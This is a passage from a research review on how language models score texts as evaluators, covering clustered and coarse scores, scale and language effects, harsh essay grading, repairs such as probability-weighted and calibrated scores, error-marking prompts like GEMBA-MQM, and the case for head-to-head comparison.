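In another experiment, however, GPT-4 often gave low scores for consistency, although the experts had rated most summaries as highly consistent with the article. It rated all four qualities in a single reply, on a scale from 1 to 10, and never gave a 5 for consistency. Its consistency scores closely tracked the coherence scores that came just before them in the reply, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the experts. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4 would judge consistency if it rated that quality alone.

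### Which scale works best for summaries?

Stureborg and colleagues tried finer scales to reduce ties. The table gives GPT-4's Kendall's tau with the experts, averaged over the four qualities. They took single answers at a temperature of 0 and averaged ten answers drawn at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's replies are.

| Scale | Possible scores for one answer | One answer | Average of ten answers |
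|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, with "weak" or "strong" added | 13 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1 to 5 in steps of a third | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

When the model scored single answers, a 10-point scale worked better than a 5-point or 100-point scale. The clustering may explain why the 100-point scale did worse than the 10-point one. If most scores on the 100-point scale are multiples of five between 70 and 100, the model is in effect using a seven-point scale.

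Factors other than the number of possible scores also matter. The second and third rows offer the same 13 values, since the researchers converted "strong 4" to 4.33 and "weak 4" to 3.67. Yet their results differ by 0.044, about as much as those for the 10-point and 100-point scales do. The best scale also depended on the quality being rated. The 100-point scale had the highest tau of any scale for coherence (0.463) and the lowest for fluency (0.308). The researchers recommend the 1-to-10 scale, which is reasonable for GPT-4 and these summaries, but the table is weak evidence for a general rule.

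The study's main limit, acknowledged in the paper, is that it used only OpenAI models. Later work found unstable scores in other models too. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Small and two Qwen3 models rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5. They then changed the order in which the prompt listed the five levels, or replaced the numerals with letters or Roman numerals. The replies and the descriptions of the levels stayed the same, but between 16% and 52% of the scores changed, depending on the model, the dataset and the alteration. GPT-4o was among the steadiest, with 16% to 28% of its scores changing. Most of the changes were small, but the labels on a scale evidently affect which level a model chooses, so a score distribution partly reflects the prompt.

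### The same solutions, scored by four models

Scores for summaries, like those for translations, could cluster near the top because most of the texts were good. Mathematics allows a cleaner test. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 70 research-level problems, each with one solution by an expert and nine by language models. Five of the nine model solutions were wrong, so half of the ten solutions to each problem deserved a low score.

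Four open models scored the solutions from 1 to 10 using the same prompt. The rubric reserved 10 for completely correct and rigorous solutions and 1 or 2 for largely incorrect ones. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used a wide range of scores, while Qwen3-30B and especially Qwen3-235B mostly gave scores close to 10. The quality of the solutions can't explain this difference, because all four models scored the same ones, and it can't explain the high Qwen3 scores, because half the solutions were wrong. These results are clearer evidence of a score-distribution bias than any of the translation data, because nobody knows for certain how many of the translations deserved a 95.

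The clustered scores still distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones better than one might expect. The second column below shows how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one for the same problem, with ties counted as half. The third shows how often the highest-scoring solution was correct.

| Evaluator | Correct solution scored higher | Top-scoring solution correct |
|---|---|---|
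| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.8% | 61.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.0% | 72.1% |

Qwen3-235B, whose scores clustered most strongly, separated correct from wrong solutions about as well as GPT-OSS-20B. It was noticeably worse at picking a correct solution as the best one, the task that clustering near 10 should harm most. But Son and colleagues ran each evaluator 64 times per solution, and averaging that many scores breaks most ties. Clustering would probably do more harm with only one score per solution.

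### Essay graders that are harsher than people

Evaluators of student essays tend to differ from humans in the opposite direction. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on the exam's 0–1,000 scale. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any scores.

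Eleven of the twelve models graded essays more harshly than the human graders did. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human graders, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Correlation with the human scores barely reflects this 219-point spread, since it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model. But the spread matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with the human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite.

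The human scores for ENEM came from online practice platforms, with no record of who had graded which essay. The English half of the study provides stronger evidence because two trained raters had scored each of its 1,400 essays. One model was no longer available for this half, but the other eleven all scored lower than the raters in each of the four sets of essays. Averaged over the sets, the gap was 12% to 31% of the score range, depending on the model. The two human raters differed by about 1%.

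Harshness could also change between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did.

#### Did the graders compress the scale?

On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. This suggests that they also compressed the scale at both ends, but errors in the human scores can produce the same pattern through regression to the mean. Suppose every essay deserves 500, and grading errors give half of them 400 and the other half 600. An evaluator that correctly gives every essay 500 will seem 100 points too generous to the "weak" essays and 100 points too harsh on the "strong" ones.

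To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first rater's score and then compared the models with the second rater, whose errors did not affect the sorting. In two of the four sets, all eleven models still became harsher, relative to the human rater, as the essays got better. The third set showed no such trend, and the fourth, made up of long narrative essays, showed the reverse. The hypotheses fixed in advance did not cover this exploratory analysis. It suggests that LLM evaluators compress the scale on some essay tasks, but it doesn't support the claim that they do so in general.

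#### Newer models and other rubrics

More recent models can also score harshly, and not only on essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, along with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Seven of the paper's datasets had human ratings on ordered scales. They covered learner essays, chatbot replies, dialogues and answers to questions.

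On six of the seven datasets, Jev and all three LLM evaluators gave lower ratings on average than people did. The same was true on six datasets when the researchers asked for more reasoning effort or switched to each company's more expensive model. The largest gap was on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, where 36.3% of people's ratings were at level 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from Jev or any of the LLM evaluators.

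Part of that gap comes from rounding. The researchers averaged the human ratings and rounded halves up, so an essay with a 3 and a 4 counts as a 4. In ELLIPSE, 46.8% of the ratings fell halfway between two levels. The Decider's average was 0.46 levels too low against these labels, but almost exactly right when halves were rounded down. Rounding probably doesn't explain the whole gap for the LLM evaluators, though. They matched the human label in only 14% to 30% of cases, while the Decider matched it in 47% to 51%, depending on how the researchers posed the question.

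The Decider was harsher than people on only four of the seven datasets, so these rubrics don't always lead to low scores. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that weren't in the text given to the evaluators. If so, some of the harshness comes from incomplete instructions, and example essays for each level might reduce it. They also cite earlier work in which LLM essay graders penalised minor errors that people overlooked. That would fit with the translation evaluators that marked errors in segments human annotators had considered perfect.

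### Higher scores in some languages

An evaluator's scores can also shift with the language of the text. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of English prompts and chatbot replies, with human translations into 22 other languages. Each prompt has a better and a worse reply. The researchers scored the worse replies because the better ones left less room at the top of the scale.

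Four LLM evaluators rated the replies from 1 to 5. The same content averaged 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian across the four. Two other models had wider gaps between their highest-scoring and lowest-scoring languages, at 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3-32B.

Zhou and colleagues link the higher scores to "lower-resource" languages, meaning those with less text available for training. They also tested four reward models, which are trained to output a score directly. For these, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of a large web archive was −0.81. The correlation was weaker for the prompted LLM evaluators, whose scores track the writing system at least as closely. The twelve highest-scoring languages include all ten with non-Latin scripts, even Japanese, Russian and Chinese, which have plenty of text online.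 The eleven lowest-scoring languages all use the Latin alphabet.

The researchers translated the scoring prompt along with the replies, and Mehrabi and colleagues found that the prompt's language alone can shift scores. However, the reward models receive no instructions and showed a similar pattern, so the translated prompts can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers suspect that models score more leniently when they are less certain. Consistent with this, the reward models gave higher scores in languages where the underlying language models found the same content more surprising. Within a single language the link was inconsistent, and more surprising replies sometimes got lower scores. In the summarization study, GPT-4 also gave higher scores to less surprising text. The summaries it gave a 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, compared with 8.2 for those it gave a 2. For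 the experts' ratings, the averages were 6.4 and 6.8. It therefore seems unlikely that models are generally lenient toward unfamiliar text, and the cause of the language effect remains unclear.

#### What "pairwise accuracy" means in this study

Zhou and colleagues argue that high pairwise accuracy can hide the language effect. Their evaluators scored each reply in a separate prompt rather than judging two replies head-to-head. A pair counted as correct if the better reply's score was at least as high as the worse one's. Ties therefore counted as correct, so an evaluator that gave every reply a 3 would have an accuracy of 100%.

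Counting ties as correct can make an evaluator look much better than it is. Suppose the better reply scores higher in 60% of pairs, the two tie in 25%, and the worse reply scores higher in 15%. The accuracy is 85% under this rule, but 72.5% if a tie counts as half correct. The four prompted evaluators averaged between 80% and 88%, and with only five possible scores, they probably often gave both replies the same one.

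Ties matter much less for the reward models, whose scores are continuous. Their results do support a narrower point about absolute scores. If an evaluator adds the same bonus to every reply in a language, the bonus disappears when one reply's score is subtracted from another's:

(score A + bonus) − (score B + bonus) = score A − score B

Language still affects the results when each score is compared with a fixed threshold. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B had a pairwise accuracy of 93% on English safety prompts and 87% on Ukrainian ones. With the same threshold for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. The experiment doesn't show whether language also affects an evaluator given both replies in one prompt.

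### Which of the four defects recur?

Clustering of scores is the defect with the best evidence across tasks. It appears in the scores for translations and summaries and in Qwen3's scores for mathematics, where it is plainly an error. It isn't universal, since the GPT-OSS models are exceptions. The essay and rubric studies mostly compare averages, so they offer little evidence about whether scores cluster.

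LLM evaluators score in coarse steps in both tasks that used a 100-point scale, translation and summarization. Most of the other studies used scales of five or ten levels, which leave little room for further rounding. Whether evaluators do the same in other tasks is therefore mostly untested.

Scores cluster toward one end of the scale in other tasks too, but the end varies. They cluster near the top for translations, summaries and Qwen3's mathematics, while nearly all the models in the essay audit gave lower scores than human graders did. A low average doesn't prove that scores cluster near the bottom, but the near-absence of 4s and 5s on ELLIPSE comes close to proving it. A threshold that works for one evaluator may therefore be far too strict or too lenient for another, or for the next version of the same model.

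The evidence is weakest for compression. Summaries rarely scored below 60, but that could partly reflect their quality. Of the tests here, only the one on English essays guards against errors in the human scores, and it gave three different results across four sets of essays.

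## Can numeric scoring be repaired?

Researchers have tried to repair numeric scoring by drawing more information from each judgement, reshaping the scores afterwards, changing the scoring range, and replacing the overall score with a list of errors. Most of these methods reduce ties or clustering, but they often don't make the evaluator more accurate.

### Weighting every possible score

Before a language model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, part of a word or number). The user normally sees only one token, which at a temperature of 0 is the likeliest one. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed using the other probabilities too. They had noticed that one digit often dominated, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and that models gave whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals. Their score is the expected value, in which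 p(s) is the probability of the score s:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

In this invented example, two outputs tie on the printed score but not on the expected one:

| Output | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

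The likeliest score is 4 for both outputs, but the runner-up is 5 for A and 3 for B.

The five probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the model may give some probability to tokens that aren't scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore divides each one by their total. Without this step, if the scores had a total probability of 90%, an output would lose a tenth of its expected score. The same method works on longer scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to rate replies from 0 to 100, gives the example of a judge that assigns 60% to "30" and 40% to "40", for a score of 34.

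Liu and colleagues could not see GPT-4's probabilities in 2023, so they estimated them by sampling 20 scores at a temperature of 1. In the example above, sampling one score for each output would put A ahead only half the time and produce a tie about 40% of the time. Averaging 20 scores for each would almost always put A ahead.

The gains for summaries were modest. On SummEval, weighting raised Spearman's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4, but GPT-4's Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues argue that the many ties in the unweighted scores had inflated tau, which is plausible because versions of tau treat ties very differently.

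#### Averaging scores for translations

The clearest test of repeated sampling for translation is Sato and colleagues' entry in WMT's 2024 quality estimation task. They collected 20 scores per translation from GPT-4o mini for translations from English into Gujarati, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. One version of their method took the plain average of the scores, and the other weighted them by their probabilities.

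For a model fine-tuned on 7,000 human-scored translations per language, averaging the sampled scores raised the mean Spearman correlation from 0.50 to 0.57. The gain was 0.072 for the plain average and 0.076 for the weighted one. The similar gains are unsurprising, since more likely scores already appear more often among the samples.

The gain was smaller when the prompt contained three scored examples and the model was not fine-tuned: averaging raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.41. With neither examples nor fine-tuning, averaging seems to have added more than 0.2 for Gujarati and Tamil, but the correlations reported for single scores look misprinted. For Tamil, the reported Kendall's tau is 0.514 and the Spearman correlation is only 0.277, although tau is normally the lower of the two.

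#### The mean against the mode

Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison of the mode (the most probable score) and the mean (the expected score). They tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on pairs of chatbot replies with a known human preference, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The figures below are for absolute scoring from 1 to 9 on one dataset, RewardBench, without written reasoning before the score.

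| Evaluator | Accuracy with the mode | Accuracy with the mean | Pairs tied under the mode | Mean's accuracy on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. A tie earns half a point, and breaking ties raises GPT-4o's accuracy by 22 points on the 17% of pairs that were tied. This adds about 3.7 points overall, close to the observed gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, compared with an observed 7.1.

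A finer scale was a poor substitute for the mean. With a 99-point range, GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often (20% of pairs), and its accuracy with the mode fell to 81.7%. Additional scores don't help if the most likely ones are still the same few numbers.

They also tried a "risk-averse" mean, which subtracts a penalty when much of the probability lies below the average. This added about half a point for both models on RewardBench and made almost no difference on the second dataset.

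#### When the probabilities are less useful

The mean works best when the model assigns substantial probability to several scores, and written reasoning tends to prevent that. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution, with scores rescaled to 0–1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Wang and colleagues explain that the model commits to one line of argument, which makes one score much likelier than the rest. Removing the reasoning raised the mean's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the four models. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points, so most of the improvement came from the smaller models.

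Many current models reason before they answer, so their final probabilities may contain little extra information. Sampling several complete answers could recover some of that information, because the model can reason differently in each one. Wang and colleagues did not test this approach.

The first token of an evaluator's output may also not be its judgement. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied evaluators that compare two replies. Three Qwen3 models began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and a verdict read from the first token's probabilities then mostly reflected which reply came first in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini began this way on fewer than 3% of pairs. The same problem could presumably affect numeric scores, so it's worth checking how often an evaluator begins with a number.

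### Reshaping the distribution

In their 2026 study of alignment tuning, Sato and colleagues also tried to reduce clustering in the tuned models. They used the English–German translations and an English dataset for grammatical error correction. The models already scored each text ten times, so the repairs were in addition to averaging those scores.

#### Temperature

Raising the temperature makes unlikely scores more likely. At temperature T, each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For output A above, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 from 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.19, 0.47 and 0.33. This makes the samples more varied but adds no information about the text.

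Sato and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Higher temperatures reduced clustering, particularly in the models where it was strongest, but did not consistently improve accuracy. Correlation with human scores was highest at 1.0 for Gemma and at 0.7 for the other three models, and the researchers conclude that the default settings are best for accuracy.

#### Calibration

Calibration gives less weight to the scores that an evaluator overuses. Each sampled score y has the weight

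weight = q(y) / p(y)

where p(y) is how often the evaluator gives that score across all texts, and q(y) is how often people do. The final score is the weighted average of the samples.

Suppose an evaluator scores a translation ten times, giving eight 8s and two 6s. The plain average is 7.6. If the evaluator gives an 8 in 60% of cases and people do so in 20%, each 8 has a weight of 1/3. If the evaluator gives a 6 in 5% of cases and people do so in 10%, each 6 has a weight of 2. The calibrated score is then

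(8 × 1/3 × 8 + 2 × 2 × 6) / (8 × 1/3 + 2 × 2) = 6.8

The rare 6s now count for more. But if all ten samples are 8s, the calibrated score is 8 whatever the weights, so calibration can't distinguish two translations that always get the same score. Calibration also requires human scores for similar texts to estimate q(y).

For translation, calibration reduced the clustering of all four models' scores, which the study measured by kurtosis, but the correlations barely changed. The last column shows the results of changing the score range in the prompt instead.

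| Model | Kurtosis, before → after calibration | Correlation, before → after calibration | Correlation with a 1–100 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 128.2 → 47.9 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 52.9 → 3.4 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 21.1 → 11.9 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2 | 4.2 → 2.7 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.37 |

A flatter score distribution is evidently not a reliable sign of a better evaluator. Mistral's scores went from extremely clustered to mildly clustered, but its correlation fell by a quarter. Llama did even worse on grammatical error correction, where its kurtosis dropped from 3.5 to 1.0 and its correlation from 0.18 to 0.02.

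#### Changing the range

The researchers compared ranges of 1–5, 0–9 and 1–100, and concluded that adjusting the range was the most promising repair. Their translation results give this conclusion little support. Moving from 0–9 to 1–100 raised the correlation by 0.06 for Gemma and 0.01 for Mistral, but Gemma's correlation was then only 0.14, too low to be of much use. The change slightly lowered the correlation for Llama and Qwen. The original 0–9 range was the best of the three for both models, and Llama did better still with calibration.

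Less clustering again did not guarantee better scores. The kurtosis of Llama's translation scores was 10.2 on the 1–5 scale, about half the 21.1 on the 0–9 scale, but the correlation did not improve.

The case for changing the range is stronger for grammatical error correction, where moving from 0–9 to 1–5 raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.33 for Mistral and from 0.18 to 0.25 for Llama, with a small gain for Gemma and a small loss for Qwen. No single range was best for every quality in GPT-4's summary ratings either. Sato and colleagues' practical advice, to tune the range on texts with human scores, is therefore sounder than their ranking of the repairs. Someone without such scores has no dependable way to choose a range.

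### The same judgement on thirteen scales

A different range can change the scores even after conversion to a common scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score its own answers on thirteen ranges, keeping the answers and criteria the same. Six benchmarks covered mathematics, science, coding, chat and instruction following. The researchers converted every score to a 0–100 scale and used the 0–5 range as the baseline. These are some of the results for Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chat prompts:

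| Range in the prompt | Average score after conversion | Scores more than 10 points from the 0–5 result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 6.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 6.6% |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 7.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 23.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 28.8% |

The largest shift in any average was the 9.1-point drop with the 0.3–0.7 range. (This figure comes from the paper's table; its text gives the largest drop as 7.5 points.) Across all benchmarks and ranges, 14.2% of individual scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Tasks that call for an overall impression were more sensitive than tasks with a checkable answer.

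Comparing ordinary scales is more useful than looking at a range of 0.74 to 1.48, which few people would choose. The average on Arena-Hard was four points lower on the 0–10 and 0–100 scales than on the 0–5 scale. A gap that size could easily exceed the difference between two good systems, so scores from different scales shouldn't be compared directly.

#### Why the top of the range matters

Scores shifted far more on some ranges whose maximum was not a whole number. On a range of 3.7 to 4.7, 59.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points compared with the 0–100 scale, as did 81.5% on a range of 6.2 to 7.2. On ranges of the same width that ended in a whole number, 14% to 16% of scores moved that much.

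The raw scores explain the difference. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0, just below the maximum, in 58.5% of cases. That converts to (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8, or 80 points out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, it gave the full 5 in 78.9% of cases. The 1.3–2.04 scale caused little trouble despite its odd maximum, because the model often gave 2.0, which converts to 95.

This is better evidence of a preference for round numbers than GPT-4's frequent 95s for translations, because the texts and criteria stayed the same and the evaluator kept giving a round number even when that number's position on the scale had changed.

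#### Do all evaluators shift as much?

Kim and colleagues tested seventeen evaluators, but only on science and mathematics questions and the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 22.7% for GPT-5-mini. It was 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger models' scores usually shifted less, although Qwen3 8B's shifted less than Qwen3 32B's.

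An evaluator's scores can shift a lot and still rank answers fairly well. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, Llama 3.1 70B scores the correct one higher 89% of the time, counting ties as half. These shifts mainly affect comparisons across scales and decisions that depend on a fixed threshold.

#### Two changes to the prompt

The researchers separately tried listing every permitted score and telling the evaluator to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. The second instruction worked better. On the 6.2–7.2 range, 64.8% of scores for a set of mathematics problems were more than 10 points away from the 0–5 result. Listing the permitted scores cut that share to 25.4%, and the instruction about the maximum cut it to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the instruction about the maximum only reduced the share from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because "excellent" is harder to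 define for a chat reply than for a mathematical answer.

These figures measure agreement with the 0–5 scale, not with people, so they show that the scores became more consistent rather than more accurate. The instruction works by making the evaluator use the maximum more often. That may be right for correct mathematical solutions, but the study did not include translations. An evaluator that already gives translations too many high scores might produce even more ties.

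### Replacing the score with marked errors

An evaluator can also list the errors in a translation and let ordinary code calculate the score. This avoids a problem seen with GPT-4o mini, whose own scores rarely matched the penalties for the errors it had marked.

Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, adapted the MQM protocol for GPT-4. The prompt contains the same three worked examples for every language pair. Major and minor errors carry their usual MQM penalties, and the penalty for a critical error is 25 points. On WMT's 2022 data, without a human reference, GEMBA-MQM put 89.4% of system pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 87.6% for GPT-4's direct scores. On the 2023 data, its system-level accuracy was 96.5%, the highest of any method.

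Error marking has its own biases. An early version of the prompt included a category for "locale conventions", such as date and currency formats, and GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of the errors it marked in this category. It once marked the word "euros" in a correct translation from Czech, perhaps because the Czech Republic doesn't use the euro. After Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, the model assigned about half of those errors to other categories and no longer marked the rest. The change improved accuracy in ranking systems by 1.7 points on their own Czech and German data, but lowered it from 89.8% to 86.5% on WMT's 2022 data.

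#### Ten judgements per segment

Lists of errors also vary from one run to the next. Junczys-Dowmunt (2025), in *GEMBA-MQM V2*, had GPT-4.1-mini judge each segment ten times, and entered this version in WMT's 2025 evaluation. For one English–German headline, the ten scores were:

−6, −6, −6, −6, −6, −11, −11, −11, −50, −55

The method first removes any score more than two standard deviations from the mean, in this case the score of −55. It then sorts the remaining nine from best to worst and weights them 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their weighted average is −8.5, compared with a plain average of −12.6.

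The weights favour lenient judgements because LLM evaluators often mark errors that aren't there, but this risks discounting harsh judgements that are correct. For the headline, the two harshest judgements, which the method removes or gives the least weight, were arguably the most accurate. The source is about a new exhibition focused on an artist's pictures of land and water, but the German version mentions a "water centre" and leaves out the exhibition.

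On WMT's 2024 data, the combined score averaged 0.728 across measures of segment and system accuracy. Single runs scored between 0.716 and 0.723, and the best trained metric, MetricX-24, scored 0.725. Using ten times as many judgements therefore raised the average by about 0.01.

The paper states that the combined score beats each single run in every category, but its results support this only for individual segments, and even there one run equals it for English–Spanish. Several single runs ranked systems better than the combined score did. This makes sense because a system's score is already an average over many segments, which cancels out most of the random variation even without repeated judgements.

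Junczys-Dowmunt also found that GPT-4o's results got much worse between December 2024 and May 2025, and could reproduce the earlier ones only with an older, pinned version of the model. Repeated judgements don't protect against such changes.

#### A score for each error

In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) tested how well GPT-4o labels errors with the GEMBA-MQM prompt. Kim marked a span in each Chinese–English translation, so the model had to classify the error but not find it. In a test set with equal numbers of major and minor errors, the model labelled 64% of the spans as major and 19% as minor. It labelled 43% as mistranslations, although only 10% were.

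A second test set contained both error-free and deliberately damaged translations. GPT-4o did not recognise any of the error-free ones as correct. The test probably exaggerates this failure, because highlighting a span suggests that something is wrong with it, and the prompt offered no severity level for a correct passage.

RUBRIC-MQM replaces the labels "major" and "minor" with a score out of 100 for each marked span, based on a detailed description of the levels. With this change, GPT-4o recognised 11.6% of the error-free translations, up from zero. Kim's conclusion that the new prompt resolves the problem is too generous, because GPT-4o still misses almost nine in ten.

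The new scores agreed more closely with people's overall ratings. On human translations from WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data, the highest Pearson correlation with those ratings was 0.351 for RUBRIC-MQM, compared with 0.099 for GEMBA-MQM. Human MQM scores reached only 0.16 on the same test, so part of the advantage may come from using a scale similar to the one people used for their overall ratings. The 0.351 is also the best result from several combinations of models and scoring rules that Kim tried on the same data, which covers only one language pair.

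### Spreading scores out and adding information

Removing ties doesn't necessarily improve an evaluator. Adding a small random number to every score would break every tie and make the distribution smoother, but it wouldn't make the evaluator more accurate. GPT-4o's modes left 17% of reply pairs tied. Random tie-breaking would get about half of these right, and a tie already earns half a point, so accuracy would stay at about 84%. Using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy to 88% because the mean was right on 72% of those pairs.

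A useful check for any repair is therefore its accuracy on the pairs that were tied before. If it does no better than 50%, it has only spread the scores out. A rule that changes every 95 into some other number can't pass, because two translations that both scored 95 will still be tied. Raising the temperature has a similar weakness, because much of the variety it adds is random.

Probability weighting can work because the probabilities contain information that the printed answer leaves out. On a yes-or-no question, for example, an evaluator prints "yes" whether it gives that answer a probability of 55% or 95%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that the printed verdict discards most of the information useful for ranking. Repeated sampling recovers some of this information when the probabilities aren't available.

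Neither method can correct for an error the evaluator has missed entirely. If it doesn't notice that "Ende März" has become "early March", its probabilities are likely to be the same for both translations, and 20 samples will give the same average apart from chance. Correcting for the error takes information from another source. Human scores are one such source. Fine-tuning on them raised the averaged correlation in Sato and colleagues' 2024 entry from 0.41 to 0.57, more than twice the gain from sampling. Having the evaluator search for specific errors can also help if it then finds the wrong date. The competing translation is another possible source. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that showing both outputs together recovered much of what coarse scores had lost.

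## Why do some evaluators prefer head-to-head judging?

People who prefer head-to-head judging mostly argue that comparing is easier than scoring. An evaluator that can't determine whether a translation deserves 85 or 90 may still be able to identify it as better than another. This idea is much older than language models, and it combines several arguments, only some of which have been tested.

### Thurstone and comparative judgement

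In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment", a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of a crime. Thurstone assumed that the impression an item makes on a person varies around some average. Judges never give a number. They only choose which of two items has more of the quality, and the researcher works out the distance between the items from how often judges choose each one. In the simplest version, where impressions of all items are independent and vary equally,

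P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (σ√2))

Here μA and μB are the average impressions of A and B, σ is the standard deviation of the impressions, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If judges prefer A 76% of the time, A's average impression is one standard deviation above B's, because Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. Comparisons alone can therefore produce a scale, though it has no zero point.

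In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) note that examiners have long used comparative judgement, and that people often find it easier to choose between two options than to score each one. WMT's early annotators also agreed with each other more when they ranked translations than when they rated them. This is a good reason to try head-to-head judging with language models, but it isn't evidence that they have the same difficulty with scoring as people do.

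### What comparison is supposed to add

One argument is that a comparison needs no fixed scale, whereas an evaluator that scores outputs separately has to apply the same standard to all of them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than comparisons when the judge model changes. The large shifts between versions of the same essay grader fit the part of that prediction about absolute scores. However, subtracting one separately assigned score from another also removes any shift that affects both equally, so an evaluator can get this benefit without seeing the outputs together.

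Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues for treating LLM evaluators as comparators. GPT-4.1-nano scored 480 chatbot responses and gave 61% of them exactly 0.85 out of 1. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with reference scores from GPT-5. When Sood subtracted the scores for pairs of responses, GPT-5 also rated the higher-scoring response as better 73.6% of the time.

That figure leaves out ties, which made up about 40% of the pairs. Counting each tie as half right gives 64.1%. Two normally distributed sets of scores with a correlation of 0.39 would put about 63% of random pairs in the same order, so the pairwise result mostly reflects the same weak correlation. In a smaller test using pairs of responses to the same prompt, the better response scored higher in 22 of 26 untied pairs. But 18 of those 26 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, and the better response scored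 higher in only four of the other eight. GPT-4.1-nano scored each response separately, so none of this tests head-to-head judging.

Another argument is that small differences are easier to notice side by side, which would improve discrimination, the evaluator's ability to tell better outputs from worse ones. This is separate from the argument that head-to-head judging forces a verdict where two scores would tie. A forced verdict, like any tie-breaker, helps only if it is right more often than a coin toss.

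The last argument is based on preference tuning, which usually starts with people choosing the better of two answers. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes that LLMs' standards are therefore closer to human ones when they compare answers than when they score them. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the suggestion. Neither paper tests it by comparing the same model before and after preference tuning.

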